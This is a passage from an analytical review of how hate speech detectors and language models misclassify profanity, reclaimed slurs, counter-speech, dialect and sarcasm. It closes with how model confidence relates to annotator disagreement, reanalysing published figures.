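"The fucking train is late again" contains a swear word but attacks nobody. Hostility can also come without swearing, as in "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve", which attacks gay people. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted HateCheck's English sentences into four sets by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. They tested Perspective, the guard model Llama Guard 3 and four open general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then hid the swear words, replaced them with the tag "profanity", or added a swear word to the end of sentences that had none.

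Hiding the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the word had caused most of those false flags. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences lowered accuracy a lot. Ye's team report that larger models lost more accuracy and that Llama Guard 3 lost less, though they show these results only in charts. The finding about size is weak because they tested only one model family, Qwen 3, in two sizes.

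Adding a swear word can also change what a sentence means. "Immigrants have moved in next door" is neutral, but "Immigrants have moved in next door. Fuck." sounds like dismay, and a model that flags it may be right. Many of HateCheck's harmless sentences name a group, so this could explain part of the drop. Hiding a swear word in a harmless sentence is a cleaner test because it rarely changes the correct label. Accuracy on hateful sentences fell when the team hid the profanity, but that profanity included slurs, and a sentence may stop being hateful without its slur.

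The team gives exact figures for REACT, a second dataset, with texts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model labelled correctly without worked examples:

| Model | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 100 | 95 | 13 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 92 | 57 | 81 |
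| Qwen 3 8B | 98 | 88 | 64 | 80 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97 | 77 | 74 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97 | 83 | 77 | 96 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97 | 77 | 58 | 80 |

Qwen 3 14B wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless texts without profanity and 23% of those with it. Llama Guard 3 did no better, despite its advantage on HateCheck. Perspective made few false flags but missed 87% of the hate without profanity. Some of the errors are debatable, since pairs of human annotators agreed on only 86% of the harmless texts with profanity, compared with 96% of those without.

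### Reclaimed slurs

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) chose 109 tweets that seemed to use a slur without hostility, all by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. One was about the importance of friendships between generations of LGBTQ+ people. The researchers turned each tweet into a template and filled it in with each of eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people.

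Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging each text twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author was an outsider. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, under which most kinds of harm counted only if an outsider wrote the text.

GPT-3.5 had a recall of 97% but a precision of 18% when judged against the labels for in-group authors, little better than flagging everything. The false-positive rates in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the published precision and recall, which are rounded.

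| Model | All texts, in-group author | Only texts that clearly come from the group | All texts, author stated and worked examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 59% | 37% |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 70% | 45% | 21% |
| Mistral-7b | 38% | 28% | 11% |

The middle column covers texts with a clue such as "some of us". Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models did worst on these texts, and the F1 scores were the lowest, at 0.24 or less. But the recall figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 texts were harmful, and precision and F1 fall when harmful texts are rare. The false-positive rates were lower than for the full set, so the models made some use of the clues, but not nearly enough.

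Simply stating that the author belonged to the group did not improve LLaMA-2's precision. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped much more, and LLaMA-2's recall fell only from 90% to 78%. Mistral's 11% is less impressive because its recall fell to 28%.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary uses of reclaimed slurs, because the team chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had already rated highly toxic. The templates provide good evidence that the models reacted to particular words. With the plain prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each general model's scores, but at most 5% in the annotators' judgments.

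Two studies from 2026 extend this work to slurs for Black people, gay people and women. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of each community whether they would want a moderation model to report a post, again assuming first that its author belonged to the community and then that the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For posts containing the n-word, the score differed from this share by an average of 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black and only 0.14 if not. Perspective scored every post with the word at 0.40 or higher. For the slur against gay people, the assumed author made almost no difference to the gap, but Perspective scored a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once far too high because the slur is also British slang for a cigarette.

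Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran four general models and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. Agreement with the majority of annotators was low (Cohen's κ between −0.10 and 0.30) and lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

The low agreement doesn't establish that, because the annotators also agreed little with each other. Their α was −0.025, slightly worse than chance, on whether a post used the n-word in a reclaimed sense. It was 0.096 for the slur against gay people and 0.211 for the one against women. No model can reliably match a majority vote that is close to random. The models' agreement was also highest for the slur against women. Perspective's high scores for the n-word are better evidence that Black users are at a disadvantage, although only six people annotated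 those posts.

One system in the study, the guard model WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it hardly distinguished between them. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so a social media post is an unusual input for it.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some systems' F1 scores and worsened others'. The guard model ShieldGemma improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language. But this F1 measures how well a system finds reclaimed uses, which made up about 59% of the posts, so labelling every post as reclaimed would score 0.74. Chance and Chang point out that ShieldGemma also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, although its average score fell by only 0.06 for those, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts.

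*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a misogynistic insult that some queer speakers use as high praise. Two toxicity classifiers gave their highest scores both to examples with reclaimed slurs and to some with other slang.

### Quoting hate in order to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. The same distinction applies to whole claims. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses a hateful claim, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it and rejects it. Counter-speech often has to repeat some of the hate speech it opposes, and people writing online often leave out the quotation marks.

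In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with replies written to counter them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, GPT-3.5 flagged 11.1%, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%. These percentages fit a sample of only 90 replies, which would mean GPT-4 made eight errors. More recent models can still make this mistake, as MiniMax did in the identity-swap study.

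When Gligorić's team asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, the model mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. The team ran the same tests on replies to misinformation. Across replies to hateful language and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those in which it had missed a mention, compared with 4.5% of those in which it had recognised one. This doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other, because a confusing reply could cause both.

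The team got stronger evidence by teaching GPT-4 the distinction between using and mentioning hateful language. Their prompt included a definition, an instruction that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and worked examples. They also had the model decide whether the language was used or mentioned before labeling the text. False positives on counter-speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while recall on hateful statements dropped only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The instruction alone brought false positives down to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%.

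That is a large gain for a small loss, but the test was fairly easy. Experts wrote the counter-speech, and the other half of the test was plainly hateful statements. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could disguise harassment as counter-speech, and this test doesn't show how often a model given the new prompt would miss such harassment.

Quotation marks and anger in counter-speech may also cause false flags. GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of the seven replies with quotation marks and six of the 83 without, but seven replies are too few to show much. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2025), in *What the #?*!*, found that detectors often confuse hatefulness with negative emotion, so detectors may flag posts that express anger at hate.

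### Dialect and the speaker's identity

The best-known early evidence on dialect comes from a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. As Hartmann and colleagues summarise it, surface features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of "White-aligned" English. A classifier can learn this correlation just as it learns to associate "gay" with toxicity. If annotators mistake ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness, for example, the classifier will reproduce their mistake.

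Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, looked at how information about the speaker affects general language models. They started with 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and marked the speaker as African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean in two ways. The explicit version put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before the sentence. For the implicit version, the small model Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. The table shows how often the label changed, as a range over the five identities:

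| Model | Explicit marker | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2% | 8–11% |

The larger or newer models changed fewer labels. Dialect had more effect than naming the speaker's ethnicity for every model except Llama-3-8B. The version that Malik, Sharma and colleagues published in 2025 used a slightly different set of models and reached the same general conclusions.

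Many of these changes were from hateful to harmless, so they are not false flags. Some are not errors either, because the rewriting sometimes changed the content. One original sentence threatened to shoot children "like a good American". In the British version, the speaker was fed up with young people and recommended "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". GPT-4-Turbo might reasonably label those two sentences differently. Llama-3-8B also refused to write 372 of the 15,000 dialect versions (2.5%) and returned an apology instead. If the researchers left the apologies in, they could account for up to about a quarter of GPT-4-Turbo's changes.

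The explicit markers, such as "The Indian person said", also turn a statement into a quotation. Without a version that says only "The person said", we can't separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of quoting. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. Llama-3-8B changed 24% of its labels for African American speakers but only 13% for British ones, so ethnicity did affect its labels. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 2.3% and 1.8%, a difference of about 15 sentences in 3,000.

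Malik and colleagues report that sentences the models had first labelled harmless were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" with African American or Jamaican markers than with the other markers. This is consistent with the 2019 finding, but machine-written dialect tends towards caricature, so a test with sentences from real speakers would be more convincing.

### Commercial moderation services

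The same kinds of error appear in products that companies sell or offer to websites. In their audit of five such services, Hartmann and colleagues measured error rates on four datasets in 2024. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, followed by the share of hateful texts that the service missed:

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
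| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen doesn't fit the 70% accuracy the audit reports for the same test. On a balanced dataset, that accuracy and a 6% false-positive rate would mean the service missed about 54% of the hate.

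The services missed the most hate on ToxiGen and SBIC, where much of the hostility is implicit, and wrongly flagged the most harmless text on HateXplain, a set of short posts with more explicit language. Perspective did unusually well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset.

The rates depend on each service's threshold as well as its ability to recognise hate. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83 for ranking hateful texts above harmless ones, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts at the threshold used.

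Two of the researchers read 928 false flags from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out what caused them. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding words and scoring the text again. For every service except Google's, 36–43% of the false flags involved slurs, reclaimed words, profanity, dialect or counter-speech, and another 22–36% were neutral or descriptive statements about a group. For Google's service, 19% were in the first category and 53% in the second.

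These shares are rough. The researchers used the SHAP results to categorize the texts, which may have led them to blame whichever word stood out. They were also unsure about 9–17% of the texts and thought another 2–13% really were hateful. Even so, hostile vocabulary seems to be about as important a source of false flags as group names.

### Who bears the errors, and the case for caution

Many of these errors affect the people hate speech detection is supposed to protect, because they are the ones who reclaim slurs against their group, speak its dialect and describe the abuse they have received. Dorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the toxicity algorithm that moderates comments at the *New York Times* rated tweets by contestants on a drag queen television show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Chance and colleagues cite research in which Black users reported censoring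 themselves to keep their posts from being suppressed.

However, a platform that can't tell who wrote a post may have good reason to be cautious. Dorn's annotators judged the same texts harmful 15.5% of the time from an in-group author and 82.4% of the time from an outsider. If $q$ is the share of authors who belong to the group, the chance that a text is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = 0.155\,q + 0.824\,(1-q)$$

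The chance that one of these texts is harmful is above 50% whenever fewer than about 48% of their authors belong to the group. A platform that considers a missed harmful post twice as bad as a false flag should flag a post when the chance of harm is above one-third. It would then flag these texts unless more than about 73% of their authors belonged to the group. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Google's very high false-positive rates could reflect a deliberate choice of this kind.

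This argument works only when the text gives no clue about its author. In Dorn's data, 464 texts clearly came from a member of the group, and only about 3% of those were harmful. GPT-3.5 flagged 59% of the harmless ones, which caution can't justify. The share of in-group authors also varies between platforms, and on a forum for queer people it may be close to 100%.

A platform could try to infer whether an author belongs to the group a slur targets. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's profile whether the user is LGBTQ+, and uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system did about as well as an ordinary BERT classifier without the estimate. Many users would also object to a platform guessing their sexual orientation, especially for so little benefit.

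Sending flagged posts to a human moderator reduces how much harmless speech a cautious detector removes, but only if the moderator judges the posts independently. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators tend to trust automated recommendations too much. If they do, the detector may remove nearly as much harmless speech as it would without review.

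## What does sarcasm do to hate detection?

To label a sarcastic message correctly, a detector has to identify that the writer isn't being literal, infer the intended meaning, and determine whether that meaning attacks a group. It can miss hateful messages or flag harmless ones. In one entry on the Turkish forum Ekşi Sözlük, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, a user calls Syrians brothers and asks "shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little bit?" Taken literally, the entry defends refugees, but Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators labelled it sarcastic and hateful. A detector can also identify mockery but get its target wrong, for example by classifying a joke that mocks an antisemitic conspiracy theory as an attack on Jews.

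The clue to a sarcastic remark's meaning is often missing from the text. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) gives the example of a reply to the news that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Hillary Clinton, "I'm officially an atheist now". The joke depends on knowing that Freeman has played God in films. The paper's best model classified the reply as sincere.

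### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Readers make this mistake too, so dataset builders have to decide whose judgment to record. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes intended sarcasm, where the author considers the tweet sarcastic, from perceived sarcasm, where a reader does. Most older datasets recorded neither cleanly. Some researchers collected tweets with hashtags such as #sarcasm, which captures only sarcasm the author chose to mark and also picks up tweets about sarcasm. Others asked annotators to judge whether a text was sarcastic.

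*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) had Twitter users label their own tweets. Each user surveyed supplied one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones, explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing sincerely. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

Three other people then labelled each of the 459 tweets in the test set, and the majority label was used. The majority missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets it called sarcastic were sincere (45%). The annotators also disagreed with each other (Cohen's κ between 0.36 and 0.39), even though Oprea and Magdy had chosen people of the same gender and country to reduce cultural differences.

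The 45% is high mainly because sincere tweets outnumbered sarcastic ones by more than four to one. The annotators misjudged only 13% of the sincere tweets. With the same error rates on a balanced set, about 16% of the tweets they called sarcastic would be sincere. The 30% doesn't depend on the balance, but some of those misses were unavoidable. One tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them, which readers couldn't have known from the tweet.

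The sarcasm detectors of the time did much worse than the annotators. The best of seven scored an F1 of 0.364 on iSarcasm but 0.874 on a dataset labelled by hashtag. The iSarcasm score is lower partly because sarcasm is rare in that dataset, where labelling every tweet sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.32. But the model's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 60% of the sincere tweets sarcastic, so little of what it had learned carried over to iSarcasm.

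This means that a hate detector's apparent error on a sarcastic message may be an error in the label. Asking the writer what they meant wouldn't fully solve the problem. Someone who mocks a group has an obvious reason to say it was only a joke, and a platform may care how the targets will understand the message as well as what the writer meant. Hate datasets therefore depend on perceived sarcasm, and the best their creators can do is give annotators enough context and record their disagreements.

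For *A Corpus of Misunderstood Irony on Turkish Social Media*, Çöltekin and Güneş (2026) collected candidate tweets whose writers had reported that someone misunderstood their irony, along with the conversation before each tweet. After three annotators checked the candidates, they concluded that such reports and irony tags may produce poor labels by themselves. In *Yor-Sarc*, a sarcasm dataset in the West African language Yorùbá, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) kept soft labels for the 16.7% of items on which most but not all annotators agreed.

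### How well do models recognise sarcasm?

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared 11 general models with encoders they trained on six sarcasm datasets, and concluded that the trained encoders did better overall. GPT-4 Turbo was the best general model, and without worked examples it beat the encoder RoBERTa on three of the six datasets. It fell far behind on iSarcasmEval, a successor to iSarcasm, with an F1 of 0.40 against 0.64. Two worked examples raised its score to 0.52. It then identified 34 of the 38 sarcastic tweets in the test set, but also labelled 58 of the 261 sincere ones sarcastic.

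The iSarcasmEval scores for GPT-4 and RoBERTa probably aren't calculated the same way. GPT-4's precision and recall are for the sarcastic class alone. If RoBERTa's were too, they would imply an accuracy of about 91%, but *SarcasmBench* reports 79%. The encoder figures may be averages over the sarcastic and sincere classes. Averaged that way, GPT-4's F1 with two examples would be about 0.70, higher than RoBERTa's.

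Gole and Miranskyy used comments from a political forum on Reddit, where people often mark sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s". They included the earlier comments in the prompt so that the models didn't have to guess the context. A version of Llama-2-13b that they trained on such comments was right 83% of the time, the same as the average person in an earlier study. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had no training on the task, was right 70% of the time. A much simpler trained program that counts pairs of neighbouring words had already reached 77% on this dataset, so some of the advantage of training probably comes from learning phrasing common on the forum.

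They also found that a newer release wasn't always better. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 59% in March 2023 to 50% in June, when it labelled almost nothing sarcastic, then rose to 58% in November. GPT-4 rose from 60% to 72% over the same period. These scores are more than three years old, and we can't infer from them how well a current model would do.

More recently, *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) still found large differences between models. On a standard irony test, a GPT model classified 74% of tweets correctly and a Gemini model 54%. The Gemini model labelled nearly everything ironic, so it recognised 99% of the ironic tweets but only 6% of the sincere ones. Giving it one worked example raised the 6% to 28%. Asking the GPT model to reason step by step, without examples, made it mislabel more sincere tweets as ironic, and the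 share it recognised as sincere fell from 67% with the basic prompt to 38%.

Recognising sarcasm is only part of the task, however. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that both safety-trained and uncensored models had serious trouble with irony when detecting hate, but their finding doesn't separate hateful irony from harmless irony, which requires a dataset labelled for both irony and hate.

### SarcasTraps

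Metin and Keküllüoğlu released such a dataset in October 2026. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, where users write short entries under a shared title. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews and Israel, and immigrants and refugees, and picked those that seemed likely to attract hostility. For example, a title about an influx of Syrians could qualify, but one about Syrian cuisine would not.

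Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate and for sarcasm. If an entry was sarcastic, they first reconstructed what the writer meant and then decided whether that meaning was hateful. They agreed less about sarcasm than about hate, but after discussion they reached consensus on all but five entries. The result was four groups:

| | Harmless | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 124 | 154 |
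| Sarcastic | 107 | 94 |

The researchers tested two encoders, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa. They trained each encoder separately on two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, Mayda and colleagues' dataset and SU-HS, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. They also gave the entries to GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B without worked examples.

The number of false flags again follows from precision and recall. GPT-4.1 caught 77 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries with a precision of 0.566, so it flagged 136 sarcastic entries in total, 59 of which were harmless. The same calculation gives the last two columns of the table below. The encoder figures are averages over the five training runs.

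| Detector | Literal hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | Literal harmless flagged | Sarcastic harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% (32 of 124) | 55% (59 of 107) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% (52 of 124) | 60% (64 of 107) |

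The encoders missed most of the sarcastic hate. Many of the missed entries used mock praise or apparent approval, and others implied a threat. The general models caught most of the sarcastic hate, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, 77 were flagged by at least one of the two models and 46 by both. Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that many of these false positives were sarcastic political comments and criticism.

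Sarcasm reduced both kinds of detector's ability to tell hateful from harmless entries by a similar amount, although they seem to fail in opposite ways. A simple measure of this ability is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for a detector that flags at random. The detectors scored 51 to 73 percentage points on literal entries and 5 to 27 on sarcastic ones, and each lost 37 to 47 points. The general models flag more entries, both hateful and harmless, so more of their errors are false positives. A stricter threshold or prompt might trade some of those false positives for misses without improving the models' understanding of sarcasm.

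The drop in precision slightly overstates sarcasm's effect on the general models, because a smaller share of the sarcastic entries were hateful (47%, against 55% of the literal ones). That difference alone would have lowered GPT-4.1's precision from 0.83 to 0.77. The rest of the drop, from 0.77 to 0.57, came from changes in its error rates. Llama's F1 on the sarcastic entries was 0.620, lower than the 0.637 it would have scored by flagging all of them as hateful.

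Sarcasm may not have caused the whole difference. The sarcastic and literal entries are different texts, and the sarcastic ones may contain more political argument or harder references. The detectors also received the title along with the entry, and the researchers had picked titles that suggested hostility, so a model may have flagged a harmless joke because of the title above it. The prompt's definition of hate speech also included attacks on a person because of their identity, whereas the annotators counted only attacks on a group.

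The sample is also small and comes from one forum in one language. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in false-positive rate is about 17 to 41 points for GPT-4.1 and about 5 to 31 for Llama. It's fairly clear that both rates increase, but not by how much. Two of the three annotators were the researchers. Neither general model was recent by October 2026, so the 55% and 60% shouldn't be used as error rates for current models.

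SarcasTraps contains no confidence scores, but its five training runs per encoder offer some evidence about one measure of confidence, agreement between runs. Depending on the encoder, 69–80% of the sarcastic hate missed by majority vote was missed in all five runs. A platform using this measure would therefore assign 100% confidence to most of these errors. The prompt for the general models told them to mention any uncertainty in their justification, but Metin and Keküllüoğlu don't report how often the models did so.

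### The same statements rewritten as irony

A study of newer models comes closer to isolating the effect of irony. For *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, Zhou (2026) prepared formal, informal social media and ironic versions of each of 300 statements. The ironic versions used *yinyang*, a Chinese social media style in which writers mock a view by appearing to endorse it. Five models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 and Kimi-K3, labelled each version as toxic, discriminatory towards a group or suspected misinformation. The model results date from July 2026.

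The error rate was 10.9% for the formal versions and 23.5% for the ironic ones, an increase of 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.7). The increase was largest for group discrimination. The models mostly erred by choosing a milder label, which fits the loss of recall in SarcasTraps. But choosing the wrong kind of harm also counted as an error, so these figures aren't rates of missed hate.

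Kimi-K3's error rate stayed at about 2.7% for all three versions, while the other four models' rates rose from 9–19% to 20–42%. Zhou suggests that Kimi-K3 may be robust to irony, or may just give nearly the same label every time.

The labels used as the correct answers are a serious weakness. Zhou's team produced them with help from an AI model, then had three outside annotators check a sample. The annotators' majority vote agreed closely with the team's labels on the formal statements (κ of 0.911), but matched them on only 53% of the 34 ironic statements in the sample. The tested models matched the labels more often, in 72% of their answers to those ironic statements, possibly because the AI model used to prepare the labels interpreted irony in the same way as they did.

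The models' error rate on the ironic sample rises from 28% to 52% when measured against the annotators' votes instead. Irony increased errors by a similar amount with either set of labels, so the evidence that it makes labelling harder is stronger than the evidence for any particular error rate. Some of the increase must also come from people disagreeing about what the ironic statements mean.

Zhou also tested four models on 80 neutral texts in the ironic style. Even when "benign" was one of the options, the models gave a harmful label 60% of the time. That is close to the rates for GPT-4.1 and Llama on harmless sarcasm, although the texts and tasks differed. The test included no literal versions of the texts, so we can't tell how many false flags the irony caused.

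Telling the models to judge what the writer meant, not the literal meaning, reduced errors on the ironic statements from 28.8% to 19.2%. A general instruction to be careful reduced them by only about 2 points. Rewriting the text in formal language first raised the error rate by 21.9 points. On the neutral texts, the false-positive rate went from 60% to 63% with the instruction about intended meaning. Zhou found no significant increase, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 8.8, so the instruction could still cause a noticeable number of extra false positives.

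Each model in this study also gave a confidence with its label, but Zhou doesn't compare those confidences with accuracy.

### Does confidence fall on sarcastic text?

In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (August 2026), Shroff measured how confident a sentiment classifier was about sarcastic tweets. The classifier, a RoBERTa encoder trained on tweets, labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Its average confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets from a later version of iSarcasm and 0.770 on 2,601 non-sarcastic ones.

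Shroff concludes that the classifier's confidence reflects its uncertainty about irony. The difference in confidence between sincere and sarcastic tweets is statistically significant but tiny compared with the variation between tweets (standard deviation about 0.17). The paper's test statistic implies that the classifier was more confident about a randomly chosen sincere tweet than a randomly chosen sarcastic one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A moderator couldn't use such a small difference to find the sarcastic tweets.

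It also doesn't show whether the classifier was well calibrated, because the tweets have no correct sentiment labels. If the classifier were right on 77% of sincere tweets and 65% of sarcastic ones, its confidence would match its accuracy on sincere tweets but be 9 points too high on sarcastic ones, even though it was lower on sarcastic tweets, as it should be. The same could happen in hate detection, but testing for it would require a dataset like SarcasTraps and the detectors' confidence scores.

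Shroff also had a small language model label 300 of the tweets ten times each, and tested whether disagreement among its answers predicted errors. Two measures of disagreement had almost the same AUROC (0.650 and 0.646), which is unsurprising because both were calculated from the same ten labels. The "correct" answers came from a majority vote of model predictions, so the test shows little about whether disagreement would reveal real mistakes.

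The other half of the study concerns text that AI has rewritten. Shroff had two small models paraphrase 5,000 restaurant and service reviews, telling them to keep the sentiment the same, and ran the RoBERTa classifier on both versions. These reviews do have correct labels:

| Text | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 82.2% | 0.056 |
| Paraphrased by Qwen3.5-4B | 88.0% | 0.045 |
| Paraphrased by Gemma4-E4B | 86.0% | 0.029 |

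Shroff's explanation is that the paraphrases removed odd formatting and personal turns of phrase, leaving text more like the classifier's training data. The paraphrasing models may also have made the sentiment more explicit, and so easier to classify.

None of this involved hate speech, and a review is usually much more direct than a coded insult. But it suggests caution about benchmarks such as ToxiGen and HateBench, whose texts were written by language models. If AI-written text is also easier for hate detectors to classify, both their accuracy and their calibration could look better on those benchmarks than on posts by people. Shroff's paraphrases can't show how large that effect would be, or whether it would hold for sarcastic text.

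## Does a model's confidence fall where people disagree?

Measures of calibration assume that every message has a right label, which in most datasets is the majority vote of a few annotators. Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet offensive. A model that labels it offensive with 100% confidence agrees with the majority, so a standard calibration test counts no error. But a moderator who saw "100%" would not know that two of the five annotators disagreed. Another approach compares confidence with the share of annotators who chose the label, which here is 60%.

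### Why a 3-to-2 vote gives two targets

The Brier score makes the difference concrete. Let $p$ be the share of people who would call a tweet offensive and $c$ the model's confidence that it is offensive. If a randomly chosen person decides whether the model was right, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the score is lowest when $c = p$. For the tweet with three votes out of five:

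| Confidence in "offensive" | Brier score if the majority decides | Brier score if a random annotator decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a similar 60/40 example to argue that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites an earlier argument that standard calibration measures are unsuitable where annotators disagree. The better target for a model's confidence depends on how it will be used. A platform with a detailed policy and a final decision-maker may only want to know what that person would decide, while one that wants to know which posts would divide its users needs the share of people who would choose each label.

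In practice, the two targets are closer than the table suggests, because five annotators are a small sample. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a tweet offensive. Some panels of five will still vote 3 to 2 the other way. Among the panels that split 3 to 2, the proportion whose majority matches wider opinion is

$$\frac{10p^3(1-p)^2}{10p^3(1-p)^2 + 10p^2(1-p)^3} = p$$

So a model that estimated public opinion perfectly and labelled every such tweet offensive would match the majority of a divided panel only 60% of the time. Its confidence on these tweets should be about 60% by either standard.

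### How 12 models labelled contested tweets

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this in the most detail. It uses MD-Agreement, a set of 10,753 tweets about subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election. Five trained annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, a broader category than hate speech. They were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split 4 to 1 on 29% and 3 to 2 on 28%. Other researchers reviewed 2,570 of the contested tweets and found only 12 annotation errors, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement. They judged that another 13% of these tweets lacked the context needed to interpret them.

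The team gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 a definition of offensive language and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy, 5–0 votes | Accuracy, 4–1 votes | Accuracy, 3–2 votes | Flagged when 2 of 5 said offensive | Flagged when 3 of 5 said offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
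| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 60% | 39% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 76% | 60% | 51% | 74% |
| o1-preview | 92% | 78% | 59% | 45% | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 74% | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 70% | 57% | 68% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 64% | 54% | 77% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 62% | 54% | 73% | 87% |
| Average of all 12 | 87% | 71% | 57% | 62% | 80% |

Much of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable, although Lu and colleagues attribute it to the models' inability to resolve subjective cases. A model that always chose the side most people would take could match only about 66% of the 3-to-2 votes, by a rough calculation that assumes all levels of public agreement are equally common. GPT-4o's 60% is not far below that. The weakest models did no better than labeling every contested tweet harmless, which would be right 55% of the time.

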